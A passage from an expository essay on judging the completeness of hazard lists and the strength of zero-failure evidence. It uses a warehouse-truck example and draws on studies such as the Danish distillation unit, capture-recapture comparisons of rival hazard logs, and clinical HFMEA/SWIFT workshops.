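*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, recommends the rule of three to anyone who might assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong. The statistician James Hanley had published the rule in 1983. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 10%.

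If the ten warehouse trucks have each run for 600 hours without hitting anyone, 6,000 hours in total, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one collision in 2,000 hours. If the director wants the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours, the trucks need to run for 300,000 hours without a collision, which would take six years at 5,000 hours a year for each truck.

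Applying the rule to each hazard separately and then adding the results exaggerates the risk. With twenty hazards and 6,000 accident-free hours, the sum would be 60/6,000, or one accident in 100 hours. But since no hazard has caused an accident, the rule applies directly to the total, which is at most 3/6,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding of pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation or decision. They recommend putting all the available information into the prior probability, and being "candid" rather than "conservative".

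The most serious limitation is the assumption that every hour is alike. Hours in which the fire alarm did not sound do not test what happens when it does. If the alarm sounded twice during those 6,000 hours and no truck blocked an aisle, then n is 2 for this hazard. The approximation 3/n is useless for so small a number, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78%. Conditions also change over time, so the record of a young fleet is weak evidence about old wiring or a new cargo. Some 30 years of flying similarly reassured the operators of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, before a fire destroyed one in 2006.

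### What testing cannot reach

For the most dangerous failures, the required rates are so low that no practical amount of testing could confirm them. Under US rules for commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable" (Rushby, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, 2017). Official guidance gives a rate of one in a billion per flight hour as an aid to judging this. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

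Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for software in critical roles often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that those who rely on such software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets them. To see the difficulty, suppose that an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000.

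Aircraft fly far longer than that without catastrophic failures, and Rushby explains why certification can nevertheless be reasonable. He separates two ways in which a system can survive n flights. It may have no faults at all, or it may have faults that happen not to cause a failure. If P is the probability that it has no faults, and q is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight, then the probability of surviving n flights is

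**P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ**

The second part shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first does not depend on n. If the engineering work before certification justifies a P of 0.9, the probability of surviving any number of flights is at least 0.9. Rushby notes that this is not enough on its own, because a regulator who certified ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one of them to have faults.

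Operating experience can supply the rest in stages. Rushby cites a result by Strigini and the statistician Andrey Povyakalo that applies when P is above 0.9. Even on the worst assumptions about q, the probability of surviving n flights in total is well above P once the aircraft has completed more than a tenth of them without failure. A thousand test flights would support a prediction for roughly the first 10,000 flights, which might cover a small fleet for a few months. Those flights, if they are also free of failures, then support a prediction for the first 100,000. Five steps lead from 1,000 flights to 100 million, which Rushby takes as the low end of the number of flights in a type's operational life.

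This is probably the best defence of operating experience, but engineers still need a complete hazard list. P is a judgement that the system has no faults, and Rushby counts the engineers' wrong assumptions about the world as faults. He also expects them to show that their hazard analysis was complete. A hazard missing from the log can therefore make P too high, and the early flights will correct the error only if they include the conditions in which the hazard causes a failure.

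### Events of a kind nobody has seen

Minor events are more frequent than accidents, and they provide evidence about what could still happen. The warehouse staff might record every time a truck stops unexpectedly, clips a rack or brakes hard near a person. The Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses such a record to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet recorded.

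The estimate is the number of types that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. An event whose type occurred only once would have been new even if it had come last, and no other event would have been. The share of events whose type occurred only once is therefore a fair guess at the chance that the next one will be new.

Suppose the record holds 200 events of 25 types, and 12 of the types have occurred only once. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%, so about three of the next 50 events should be of types the staff have not recorded. If the safety case includes the claim that the log covers everything that can happen to the trucks, the estimate is evidence against that claim, even without a theory about which hazards are missing.

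The estimate covers how often new types of event will occur, not how harmful they will be, so a fatal event that happens once in 100,000 hours adds almost nothing to the 6%. If no type has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, although rare types may still exist. The estimate also depends on how finely the staff divide events into types. An engineer who files every unexpected stop under "truck stopped" will have fewer types that occurred once, and so a lower estimate, than one who records the reasons. Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that people report what they see.

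### If nobody knows p or d

One objection is that engineers do not know p or d for a hazard that nobody has found, so the formula turns guesses into a credible-looking percentage. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) supports this objection. They examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a system may enter service.

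The objection applies to the exact figures, but much of the reasoning holds even if engineers can argue only for the order of magnitude of p and of the chance of a miss, 1 − d. The table shows the probability that a hazard exists when a search has found nothing.

| Probability before the search | d = 0.1 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

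If the engineers can say only that the search would probably have missed the hazard, the d = 0.1 column shows that the search made little difference, whatever they believed beforehand. Their confidence then comes from their prior belief, and they should defend that belief directly. A tenfold reduction requires a search that would miss the hazard no more than about one time in ten, and a hundredfold reduction requires a miss rate of about one in a hundred. A reviewer can challenge a claim of such a reduction without knowing the exact miss rate, for instance by asking whether the team would have noticed the hazard in nine warehouses out of ten.

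Doubt about the search also limits how strong its result can be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and that much of the uncertainty comes from what they do not know. If the warehouse engineers think there is one chance in ten that the hazard lies outside the reach of their otherwise perfect method, the search has a one in ten chance of missing the hazard if it exists. No improvement within the method can reduce that chance, so if the hazard's probability was 30% before the search, finding nothing cannot lower it below about 4%. To lower it further, the engineers would need a reason to believe that the method reaches hazards of this kind, or a different type of search.

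If they cannot argue for even a rough value of d, finding nothing gives them no reason to believe that the hazard is absent, and the director still has to decide what to do. Walton gives the example of a sensible person at a firing range, who treats a gun that may or may not be loaded as loaded. Hinton replies that this is advice about how to act, not an inference that the gun is loaded. On that principle, the director could keep the trucks out of the escape aisles until the company has held a fire drill with the trucks running, without first settling how likely they are to block the way.

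## What it would mean for a hazard list to be complete

Engineers cannot check the completeness premise directly, because they have no master list of hazards to compare with the log. They can check something narrower, which is whether the list has an entry for every hazard that:

- arises inside the stated boundary of the system;
- involves only things that appear in the model of the system;
- is visible at the chosen level of detail;
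- can lead to a harm on the agreed list of harms.

A list that passes this test is complete relative to those four choices. If the engineers change one of them, the list can become incomplete without anyone editing it.

| Choice | What the warehouse engineers chose | What a complete list could then omit |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | From the truck leaving the charging bay to its return | A battery fire during charging |
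| Model | A diagram of the trucks, traffic computer and wireless link | The fire alarm cutting power to the wireless network |
| Level of detail | The scanner as one part that either works or fails | A working scanner that does not detect a person in dark clothing |
| Harms | Deaths and injuries | Pallets dropped in an empty aisle |

To support the completeness premise, the engineers therefore have to argue both that the list is complete relative to their choices and that nothing outside those choices matters to the decision. A HAZOP record can help only with the first argument.

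### A distillation unit in Denmark

In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), Taylor, Hansen and colleagues tried to measure completeness on a real plant. The Danish company Grindsted Products was building a unit to separate methanol, which is flammable and poisonous, from another product. Engineers from the company and researchers from Risø National Laboratory analysed the unit with several methods and compared the results.

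They defined completeness both as the proportion of potential sources of risk that the analysis finds and as the proportion of the actual risk that it finds, measured as expected loss. If the warehouse log contains 19 of 20 hazards, but the missing one accounts for 60% of the expected loss, the log is 95% complete by the first definition and 40% complete by the second. The second is more useful to the site director.

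Taylor and colleagues concede that calculating completeness is partly circular, because it requires knowing the total risk. In place of that total, they used a method that is complete within narrow limits, accident records from similar plants, and experience with the plant itself. The score depends on which substitute is used. Their methods together scored 100% on the roughly 200 hazards that an analyst could identify from diagrams, but only because those were the problems the team had identified. Checks during commissioning revealed about twenty more hazards that no diagram could have shown, which lowered the score of the desk analyses to about 90%. Even that figure assumes that no hazards remained to be found, and the team wrote just after the plant started up.

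HAZOP has been described as "internally complete" because it covers every disturbance in a model made up of energy balances, mass balances and the properties of substances. The team's analysis missed hazards that depended on things the model left out, such as low points in the piping where liquid could collect, or the residue's tendency to form scum. The analysis forms also left out the height of components, so the team overlooked that methanol could flow back down from a raised pipe and escape through a pump.

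In the last days of testing, a check of the plant's boundary showed that a single fault in the controller could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. Taylor and colleagues recommend choosing a boundary by asking "What hazards are we omitting, and why". In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) sets a similar aim for the whole analysis, that the analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which he has not investigated.

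### Starting from failures

Analysts who start from failures have no natural place to stop. A machine with 100 components, each of which can fail in three ways, has 300 single failures, 44,550 combinations of two and about 4.4 million combinations of three. Each failure also has causes, which have causes of their own. These counts also leave out accidents in which every part works as designed. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the task as exploring "potentially infinite spaces" with finite resources.

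In practice, analysts use stopping rules. Taylor and colleagues found that their list of abnormal plant states could in principle be endless, so they considered only conditions in the part of the plant that an operator's action normally affects, faults in the equipment the action uses, and faults that enlarge the affected part, such as a valve left open at its edge. They mostly ignored double failures. These rules are sensible, but the list is complete only within the limits they set.

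The starting points can sometimes form a finite list. For operators' mistakes, Taylor and colleagues used ten types of error that they considered logically complete, including acting too early, too late, too much, or on the wrong object. A procedure with 15 steps then gives 150 questions, and a team can answer them all. They still overlooked a dangerous action, because the 15 steps covered only normal operation and operators take that action to recover from a problem.

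In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) finds it odd that people call completeness impossible. He recommends that analysts state an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that they have found every hazard that meets it, and then ask what the criterion fails to cover. For his own criterion, analysts list all the objects in the system, their properties and the relations between them, then look for every hazard they can express in that vocabulary.

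In his message, Ladkin also reports that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that an example in a book by Leveson did not give a complete hazard analysis. Ladkin's colleague Jan Sanders then applied the vocabulary method to the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had missed. This is one example, reported by a promoter of the vocabulary method, and nobody in the account claims that another analysis would find nothing new.

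### Starting from losses

Top-down methods such as STPA begin with a few losses and the system-level hazards that could lead to them. For the trucks, the hazards might be that a truck or its load comes too close to a person, that a truck blocks a route people need, and that a truck releases something harmful, such as smoke or brake fluid. This list is short enough that the engineers can plausibly claim it covers every injury the trucks could cause, and a reviewer can test that claim in an afternoon.

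But a list can be complete in this sense and contain almost no information. "The truck injures someone by touching them" and "the truck injures someone without touching them" together cover, by logic alone, every injury the truck could cause. The blocked escape route falls under the second, but an engineer who wrote that entry would not have learned that the fire alarm can stop the trucks. Engineers can still miss specific causes and scenarios when the top-level list has no gap.

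In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) presents a more rigorous version of the top-down claim. He suggests starting with a description of the system so simple that it is almost obviously correct. Engineers then add detail in small steps, proving mathematically that each version is faithful to the one before, so any doubt about completeness concerns only the first description. His group did this for a mobile-phone protocol, which it first described as a queue with two operations, adding a message at one end and removing one from the other. The proofs ran to about 100 pages.

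Ladkin acknowledges that other systems may be harder to describe. For the trucks, the first description might be that pallets move from the dock to the aisles and nobody gets hurt. To prove that a detailed design satisfies it, the engineers would need assumptions about the building, including that trucks can stop anywhere without harming people. The proof could be valid even if that assumption was false. The engineers would then have to doubt their list of assumptions instead of their list of hazards, and it is just as hard to show that the list of assumptions is complete.

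The top-down list is still useful because it gives each newly discovered cause a place and can direct more detailed work. *Hazard identification based on plant functional modelling* (Rasmussen and Whetton, 1993) presents a plant-level method for the process industry that serves this second purpose. A complete top-level list is most valuable when a control works whatever the cause of the hazard. For example, a fence between trucks and people prevents collisions whether the scanner is dusty or the brakes are worn. If the control is a scanner that tests its own window, the engineers also need the list of causes.

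### Missed hazards, missed causes and wrong estimates

A scenario is a sequence of events and conditions that leads from a cause, through a hazard, to harm. An analysis can go wrong at different points in that sequence, and the distillation unit had an example of each.

The team missed one hazard entirely. Drain cocks on the kettle's heating jacket pointed at the insulation of a neighbouring pipe, so opening them would splash the operator with hot water. Drawings rarely show such details. The equivalent for the trucks would be not thinking of leaks at all, and so missing that leaked brake fluid could make people slip on a walkway.

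In another case, the team knew of the problem but missed a cause. Somebody had installed a mixing valve for hot and cold water the wrong way round, and several engineers examined it without noticing. Taylor and colleagues concluded that analysts should add this to the list of causes of water supply failure. In the warehouse, entry 4 is a truck moving towards a person too fast to stop, and its only listed cause is dust on the scanner window. Worn brakes would be a missed cause, and that entry's control, a scanner that tests its own window, would not protect against them.

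The team also underestimated a hazard that it had listed. It knew that the product could freeze and block the condenser, but did not consider this serious because it expected the cooling water to stay above the product's freezing point. The water was sometimes colder, and blockages were more frequent than expected. Similarly, the warehouse engineers might rate a collision after a lost signal as unlikely because they expect to lose the signal once a month, when metal goods on the racks block it several times a day.

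An engineer could classify the fire alarm as a missed cause or a missed hazard. Entry 12 covers trucks that have lost contact with the traffic computer, and the alarm is one more way to lose contact. If it is a missed cause of that hazard, the log had no missing hazard, and the existing control, braking to a halt within a second, appears to deal with the problem. But if the hazard is trucks blocking an escape route, the log missed it, and braking to a halt is the cause. The second classification is better for safety because it shows that the control has to change. A team that wants to report a complete hazard list has a reason to prefer the first, so a claim of completeness means little unless the engineers say how broadly they worded the entries.

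### Unknown scenarios on the road

Makers of driver assistance and automated driving systems use ISO 21448, a 2022 standard that does not rely on a complete list of hazards. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means avoiding harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, or a driver may trust the system on a road it was not designed for.

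The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. An earlier edition called the hazardous ones unsafe. Two of the groups contribute to the risk:

- **Known hazardous scenarios**, such as low sun that blinds the camera. The engineers can redesign the system, restrict its use and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
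- **Unknown hazardous scenarios**, which nobody has described. The engineers search for them with varied road tests, simulation and randomised inputs, and each one they find joins the known group.

The manufacturer has to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, give evidence that the remaining risk from the known and unknown hazardous groups meets them, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. It doesn't have to prove that the unknown group is empty. If the criterion were less than one harmful event in ten million kilometres, the rule of three would call for 30 million kilometres without one. This evidence concerns the size of the remaining risk, as in Taylor's second definition of completeness, and the engineers can collect it without listing the scenarios. The less the test routes resemble the roads where people will drive, the weaker the evidence is.

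Whether a scenario counts as known also depends on who knows it. In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial at which a junior engineer suspects that the pilot will have too many tasks, but stays quiet because he is unsure whether it matters. He knows of the scenario, but the analysis does not include it. To help people recognise such concerns, Leong and colleagues compiled a reference of possible causes from more than 30 safety-related topics, grouped under human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. They say the reference "cannot claim to be complete" and warn against relying on it too much.

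### Leaving no doubt that could change the decision

Rushby sets a much higher standard. He wants a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that the engineers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Similarly, the warehouse director could approve the trucks based on an incomplete log and be right that nobody will get hurt, if the fire alarm happens never to sound during working hours.

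Rushby adds a claim to the argument, that the listed hazards "are the only hazards", so that the conclusion follows by logic. He defends this step because it lets reviewers direct their doubts at the evidence for the added claim, such as the method of analysis, how diligently the team applied it and how well it has worked in the past. He rejects the separate confidence argument that Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose, because engineers who know of a gap in their reasoning should fill it, and engineers who know nothing about the gap cannot say how much doubt it creates.

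Both approaches make the completeness premise explicit, but neither makes it more likely to be true. Rushby accepts that nobody is omniscient, and says the practical standard is that the engineers cannot imagine new evidence that would change their belief. But the engineers also used their imagination to write the list, so a hazard they failed to imagine would not reduce their confidence. His remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view look for objections.

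Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat residual risks as one of four perspectives on indefeasible confidence, alongside logic, probability and debate with critics. Their approach allows some doubts to remain if the people responsible have examined and consciously accepted them. An unidentified hazard cannot be one of these doubts because nobody can examine it. The people responsible can accept only the general possibility that such a hazard exists.

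Rushby himself considers the standard credible only where both the system and the world around it are predictable, as with traditional aircraft. Control of an aircraft's wing and tail surfaces has to change between a slow take-off and fast flight at altitude. A single program that adapted itself could handle this, but American regulators consider such programs too unpredictable, so manufacturers instead use as many as 30 separately certified sets of control rules.

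Others doubt that such confidence is possible for novel systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) call the doubt inevitable in the title of their paper, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*. Strigini (2025) describes how society demands the same stringent assurance for an automated car as for an airliner, and asks whether this should reassure the public. Part of Rushby's evidence for "the only hazards" is the method's past success, but a new type of system has little track record. A method that worked for aircraft with trained pilots may do worse for cars among pedestrians, and nobody can know how much worse until the cars have driven a long way.

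Bennett (2016), answering Ladkin under the same title, accepts that completeness may be hard to prove mathematically but says that engineers are only required to use their best efforts. Best efforts may be a fair test of whether engineers did their jobs, but the director has to decide whether the trucks are safe. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018), a note from a consultancy that trains teams in process hazard analysis, attributes missed scenarios partly to limits in the methods, not only to the people applying them.

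## How much different methods and teams find

The value of a search that found nothing depends on its detection probability, which engineers usually have to guess. Researchers have tried to measure it instead by having two teams analyze the same system, applying different methods to it, or checking a hazard list against accidents. They want to know the coverage of a team or method, meaning the share of a system's hazards that it finds. As in the Danish study of the distillation unit, they have to measure coverage against a substitute, such as another team's list or a file of incident reports, because nobody has a complete list.

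### Two contractors and one requirement

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) studied two companies competing for a British military contract. The Ministry of Defence had them develop rival designs for a piece of equipment that would travel on a land vehicle. Both companies started from the same statement of user needs and had to follow the same defence safety standard. Each used HAZOP, checklists and its experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers had comparable qualifications and spent almost the same time on three early safety tasks (344 and 350 hours).

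An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs halfway through this phase of the project, and a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again at the end. The auditors often had to use judgement to decide which entries described the same hazard. The researchers matched one company's "exposure to excessive noise" with the other's "high audible noise level", although the second wording could also cover an enemy hearing the equipment. One company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, where the other wrote only "human error". Some entries had no counterpart, such as excessive vibration in one log and inadequate ventilation in the other.

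Caseley and colleagues then estimated how many hazards both companies had missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. If half the fish in a later catch have tags, about half the fish in the lake probably have tags.

For hazards, one team's list plays the part of the tagged fish and the other team's list is the later catch. Let N1 and N2 be the number of hazards each team found, N12 the number they both found, and N the unknown total. If the teams searched independently, the first team's share of the second team's list should be about the same as its share of all the hazards:

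**N12 / N2 = N1 / N, so N = N1 × N2 / N12**

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so its 20 hazards should be half of the total, which makes the estimated total 40. Together the teams found 35 different hazards, so about five remain that neither found. Caseley and colleagues call each team's share of the estimated total its efficiency, which here is 50% for the first team and 75% for the second.

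The table gives the results for the military project, leaving out some optional features that the customer later abandoned.

| | Halfway | End of phase |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in contractor 1's log | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards in contractor 2's log | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards in both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in the two logs together | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67 | 47 |
| Contractor 1's efficiency | 67% | 85% |
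| Contractor 2's efficiency | 49% | 88% |

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the analysis maturing. They conclude that it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% of hazards this early in a project, but stress that theirs is a single case. The comparison also meant the Ministry could tell the winning company about hazards that its log might have missed.

The estimated total fell from 67 to 47, which is fewer than the 56 different hazards the two logs already contained at the halfway point. Some of those hazards may have disappeared because the companies changed their designs. The companies may also have merged entries, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two wordings as one hazard. To the extent that merging and looser matching explain the drop, the rise in efficiency does not reflect better searching.

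The two companies also disagreed about how bad the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared in both final logs. They differed by one level on seven, by two on three, and by three on the remaining two, which one company rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of these differences were reasonable, because one design used more toxic materials. But a hazard rated negligible may never get a control, so even when both companies logged a hazard, they might not both have dealt with it.

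### Why easy hazards make the estimate too low

The capture-recapture formula assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. In practice, some hazards are obvious and both teams find them, while others are obscure and both miss them.

In the earlier example of a system with ten easy hazards and ten hard ones, two teams would each find about ten, and an average of 8.2 hazards would appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. The teams would have found about 12 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that almost nothing is left, but about eight hazards would be missing from both lists.

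Caseley and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 20, and all 20 are among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30 and an efficiency of 100% for the team with the longer list. These figures would be the same whether that team found every hazard or the other team did a quick job and picked up only the easy ones.

This matters for the military project, where the final estimate implies that the two companies together missed less than one hazard. Caseley and colleagues count the common standard, similar staff and equal effort as reasons to trust the comparison. These do make the comparison fairer, but two teams with the same training, method and instructions are also likely to overlook the same hazards, which makes the formula's total too low.

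Shared blind spots can make the estimate too low, but other errors push it up. If an auditor fails to recognise that two entries describe the same hazard, N12 is too small and the estimated total too large. The same happens if the two teams divide the work, say between hardware and operators, because they will find few of the same hazards even if each does its own part well.

### Reliability, coverage and validity

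Two decades earlier, Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had evaluated HAZOP and work safety analysis, a method for finding the dangers in a person's tasks. He did this partly because critics were complaining of omissions in safety analyses at a time when some authorities were beginning to require them. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, added that the critics themselves had little evidence, since few people had evaluated the methods scientifically. He used three measures, which Caseley and colleagues set out as fractions:

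- **Reliability** is the number of hazards that one team found, divided by the number that all the teams in the experiment found.
- **Coverage** is the number that one method found, divided by the number in the experiment that belong to the kinds the method is meant to look for. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
- **Validity** is the number of hazards in accident reports that the method found, divided by all the hazards in those reports.

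The same list can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a HAZOP team lists 20 hazards of the warehouse trucks and another team lists 15, with 12 on both lists. Together they have 23 hazards, of which 21 are of kinds that HAZOP is meant to find. Over the next year, incidents reveal six hazards, four of them on the HAZOP team's list. The true number of hazards, which nobody knows, is 40.

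| Measure | Hazards the HAZOP team found | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suokas's coverage | 20 | 21 | 95% |
| Reliability | 20 | 23 | 87% |
| Efficiency from capture-recapture | 20 | 25 (estimated) | 80% |
| Validity | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| True share of hazards | 20 | 40 | 50% |

A company could accurately quote any of the first four figures, and a reader who does not ask what the list was compared with could easily mistake that figure for the last one.

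Caseley and colleagues report that Suokas measured a coverage of 89% and a validity of 71% for HAZOP. The teams' reliability reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments. It fell to as low as 50% when he also counted deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and permanent dangers in the workplace. The teams therefore agreed more about which hazards were present than about how they might cause harm.

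In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards of one part of the system. Suokas thought omissions came largely from the way the methods search, which he described as closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm. Even in HAZOP, where the leader applies every guideword to every part, the team still has to think of what "more" or "late" could mean at each point. Caseley and colleagues found no published evidence that industry had taken up Suokas's measures.

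### Two workshops in one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods on a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups held separate workshops on the same day. One used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a leader asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted to healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Nobody took part in both, but the same people led both workshops and both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

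The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Two of the researchers then compared the lists.

| | SWIFT group's risks | HFMEA group's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

The numbers in the first two rows differ because one risk on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other. Even counting partial matches, fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other. The lists overlapped even less on the most serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to twelve of the risks it thought worth analysing further. None of the twelve had a full match on the SWIFT group's list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that somebody records an incorrect dose.

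Potts and colleagues used a variant of the capture-recapture formula to estimate that about 190 risks exist, compared with the roughly 110 that the two groups had found. This estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately on which risks matched (0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they added a category of partial matches and counted each as half. Counting partial matches in full would have given about 150 risks, and ignoring them about 260.

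The design also makes it hard to say why the lists differed. The groups had different members as well as different methods, and the HFMEA workshop took six hours, including lunch, while SWIFT took two. Nobody in either group had used such methods before. The shared leaders might also have carried ideas from the SWIFT workshop into the HFMEA one, which would have made the lists more alike.

Reviews of past incidents, interviews with staff and discussions at the service's governance board had already drawn attention to poor communication with patients' family doctors, the choice of blood-testing machine and the suitability of rooms, but these were largely absent from both groups' lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the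 method's structure. Potts and colleagues put much of the problem down to the diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's own control.

After the workshops, nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care, and nine thought the process needed more time. They could not see the other group's list when they answered, so their confidence is poor evidence of how much they had found. A safety case that relies on the judgement of the people who did the analysis has the same weakness.

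### Checking lists against incidents

Methods can also be tested against accidents and near misses, which doesn't rely on another team having thought of the hazards. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and took another 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the contributing factors four methods would have identified if engineers had applied them across the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, an analysis of operators' errors, and MORT, which looks at management oversight.

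Overall, they judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading the state of the process were the hardest to identify. They expected the methods to identify management factors mostly in general terms, and less often as the specific problem that led to the incident.

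Nobody had carried out these analyses before the incidents, so the scores depend on the evaluators' judgement of what a team would have noticed. People who know how an incident happened can easily believe that a competent team would have foreseen it, so the scores may well be too high.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two teams' predictions with reported incidents. The teams, from two hospitals in the same English health service trust, had each used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Three years of the trust's incident reports included 22 within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of these (59%) were of types the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

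Omitted doses were the most commonly reported problem with these drugs, and neither team had listed them. "Fails to operate" is a standard failure mode in FMEA, so an evaluator asked afterwards would probably have said that the method would find an omitted dose. This is a reason to doubt Suokas and Pyy's figure of 55%. It also shows the limits of adding a team. According to Potts and colleagues, the two antibiotic teams had few risks in common, so each added a good deal to what the other found, but both missed omitted doses.

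The 59% figure comes from only 22 incidents, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The nine unforeseen incidents were of only two types, so counting types instead of incidents would give a different result. Shebl and colleagues point out that incident reports capture few of the things that go wrong. In one comparison they cite, a hospital's reporting system detected about 6% of the adverse events found by a review of patients' records. The foreseen incidents in the database had caused no harm or only minor harm, so the test provides little evidence about rare and severe hazards, which a safety case most needs to include.

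Shebl and colleagues also sent the teams' results to 56 other health professionals who had earlier declined to take part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out failures missing from the results, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age.

### Which method finds the most

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA and FMEA with fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an unwanted event and work back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, mostly master's students, into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different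 system each time, after two hours of training in the method.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of types of requirement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most effective method but took the most time. The differences in the share of requirements each method found were statistically significant, but the experiment produced only nine reports, three for each method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and a professional who had used FMEA for years might do better with it.

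The experiment counted software safety requirements rather than hazards. These requirements are rules the software must follow, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving. One hazard can lead to many requirements, so a method that encourages people to write detailed rules will score well even if it reveals no additional hazards. Fault tree analysis had a further disadvantage because it starts from an event that somebody has already identified.

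The shares in the first column add up to 100%. With duplicates removed, this could happen only if no two groups ever wrote the same requirement for the same system. More likely, the total counted shared requirements more than once. In that case, the 44% for STPA is its share of everything the groups wrote, not of the requirements they could have found.

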